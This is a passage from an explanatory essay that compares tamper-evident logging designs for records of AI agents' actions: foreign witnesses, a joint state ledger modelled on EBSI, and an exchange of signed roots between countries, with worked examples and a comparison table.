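An agent log could work with far fewer witnesses, provided that no government controlled many of them. Suppose four countries each run one, and a root counts only if three have signed it. To get two conflicting versions signed, the operator needs six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses have to sign both, which can't happen if only one is dishonest. In general, it takes 3f + 1 witnesses to withstand f dishonest ones, so a group with one witness from each of the 27 EU countries could withstand eight.

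If the housing office logged its wrongful rejection of Daniel and the government later deleted the entry, the new root wouldn't extend the old one, and honest witnesses would refuse to sign it. But if the office never submitted the rejection, the witnesses would sign every version of the log. The witnesses also couldn't force the operator to show Daniel an entry it had kept.

A government could also keep running the log without the witnesses' signatures. This would embarrass the government, but it would have practical consequences only if courts and software refused to accept roots without those signatures. A government that controlled the software for checking agent logs could remove the foreign witnesses from the software's list, much as Yandex can drop a certificate log.

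### A ledger that several states run

Governments could go further and run one log together. Each would keep a full copy, and a new entry would count only when enough of the states' computers had accepted it. If one government deleted Daniel's rejection from its copy, the other copies would still contain it.

The closest existing system is the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI). The European Commission and a partnership of European countries, including Norway and Liechtenstein, began work on it in 2018. Approved organisations in the participating countries run the computers that maintain the ledger, so governments decide who takes part. In 2024 a smaller group of EU countries set up a joint legal body, EUROPEUM-EDIC, to take over the system. Setting up a permanent organisation therefore took about six years, even among countries that already share courts and a parliament.

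EBSI's documented uses have mostly been pilots. In one of the best known, universities issue digital diplomas that employers in other countries can verify. Students keep their own diplomas, and the ledger holds the information needed to check that a university is genuine and authorized to issue them. A similar system for AI agents would be closer to a shared registry than to an activity log. A shop in Lisbon could use it to confirm that a Finnish agent's provider was genuine, but not to find out what the agent had done. The pilots are also weak evidence that states could jointly log millions of actions a day.

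To protect privacy, a joint log would have to hold only hashes, and someone else would have to keep the original records. Sharing control also wouldn't stop member governments from agreeing to misuse the log, for example to track a protest movement.

### Exchanging signed roots

Countries that want to keep their own logs could exchange only what they need to check each other's. Take Jonas, the man in Leipzig whose agent bought a rug from Jaipur:

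1. His agent creates a random number for the purchase and passes it to all four companies, which include it in their reports to the German, American, Singaporean and Indian logs.
2. Every hour, each national operator signs its root and sends it to the other three, which add it to their own logs.
3. When Jonas sues, the German court asks India for any entry with that number.
4. India sends the entry with a proof that it is in the log. The court checks the proof against the root that Germany received at the time.

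Derivatives regulators already use common transaction identifiers, so the first step is realistic for companies that report to a regulator. The second step would require very little storage. A year of hourly roots from one country comes to about 560 kilobytes. If all 27 EU countries took part, each would store about 15 megabytes a year from the others, plus the signatures.

In Jonas's dispute, only the German log shows a cancellation, at 00:05. If a German official had added it a week later to help him, the entry wouldn't match any root India received that night. If it does match the 01:00 root, an Indian judge knows the record existed by then. The judge still can't tell whether the shop received the message, and an operator could alter entries between hourly exchanges without anyone noticing.

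The shared number would also expose some omissions. If it appeared in three companies' logs but not the fourth's, the court could ask the fourth company why, though an exemption might explain the gap. If all four companies left out the purchase, the court could not detect the omission from the logs.

This arrangement seems better than a joint ledger for most countries. Each could join by adding one field to its log and leave without damaging anyone else's records, and the log's content would stay in the country. The main weakness is that India could refuse to send the entry or claim that it didn't exist, and the root alone couldn't disprove that claim. The countries would need an agreement that let courts obtain matching entries, preferably with a deadline. No group of countries appears to exchange roots of agent logs yet.

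### Which designs need the state to obey its own law

| Design | Risk it addresses | Whom people have to trust | Evidence of real use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record of searches | Secret searches | Whoever files the entries, and the judges | Estonia's tracker, with 22 databases; Frankle and colleagues' design only in tests | The searching agency files nothing |
| Split custody | One body reading the log alone | Enough key holders to refuse an improper request | None found for a state log of this kind | Holders collude, or a new law takes their shares |
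| Foreign witnesses | A rewritten log, or different versions for different people | Enough independent witnesses | Prototype tests with up to 33,000 witnesses | The event never reaches the log |
| Joint state ledger | One state changing a shared record | Enough member states | EBSI, mostly in pilots | Members collude or can't agree |
| Exchange of signed roots | National logs that nobody abroad can check | Each state to log events and release entries | Common identifiers in derivatives; no exchange of agent-log roots found | A state withholds the entry |

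The public record and split custody depend most on the state obeying its own law. Nothing outside the country prevents the police from leaving searches unreported or parliament from changing who holds the keys. A foreign key holder makes split custody less dependent on domestic law, but only for entries that deployers have already encrypted.

Foreign witnesses, a joint ledger and exchanged roots can produce evidence even when a government breaks its own law, because it can't take back a root that another country, such as Japan, has already saved. These designs still depend on the government to submit its own agents' actions and, if the content of the entries is stored only in its own country, to release entries when a court asks. The evidence may also achieve little if domestic courts ignore it.

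The best protection against missing entries is to have someone else record the same event. If Daniel's own deployer could log his rejection letter with an operator the government didn't control, the housing office's failure to log it would be visible. No one else can record an intelligence agency's search unless a separate body holds the data and is willing to report the search. Estonia's ministry could act against the police and the security service because it didn't need their permission to cut off their access.
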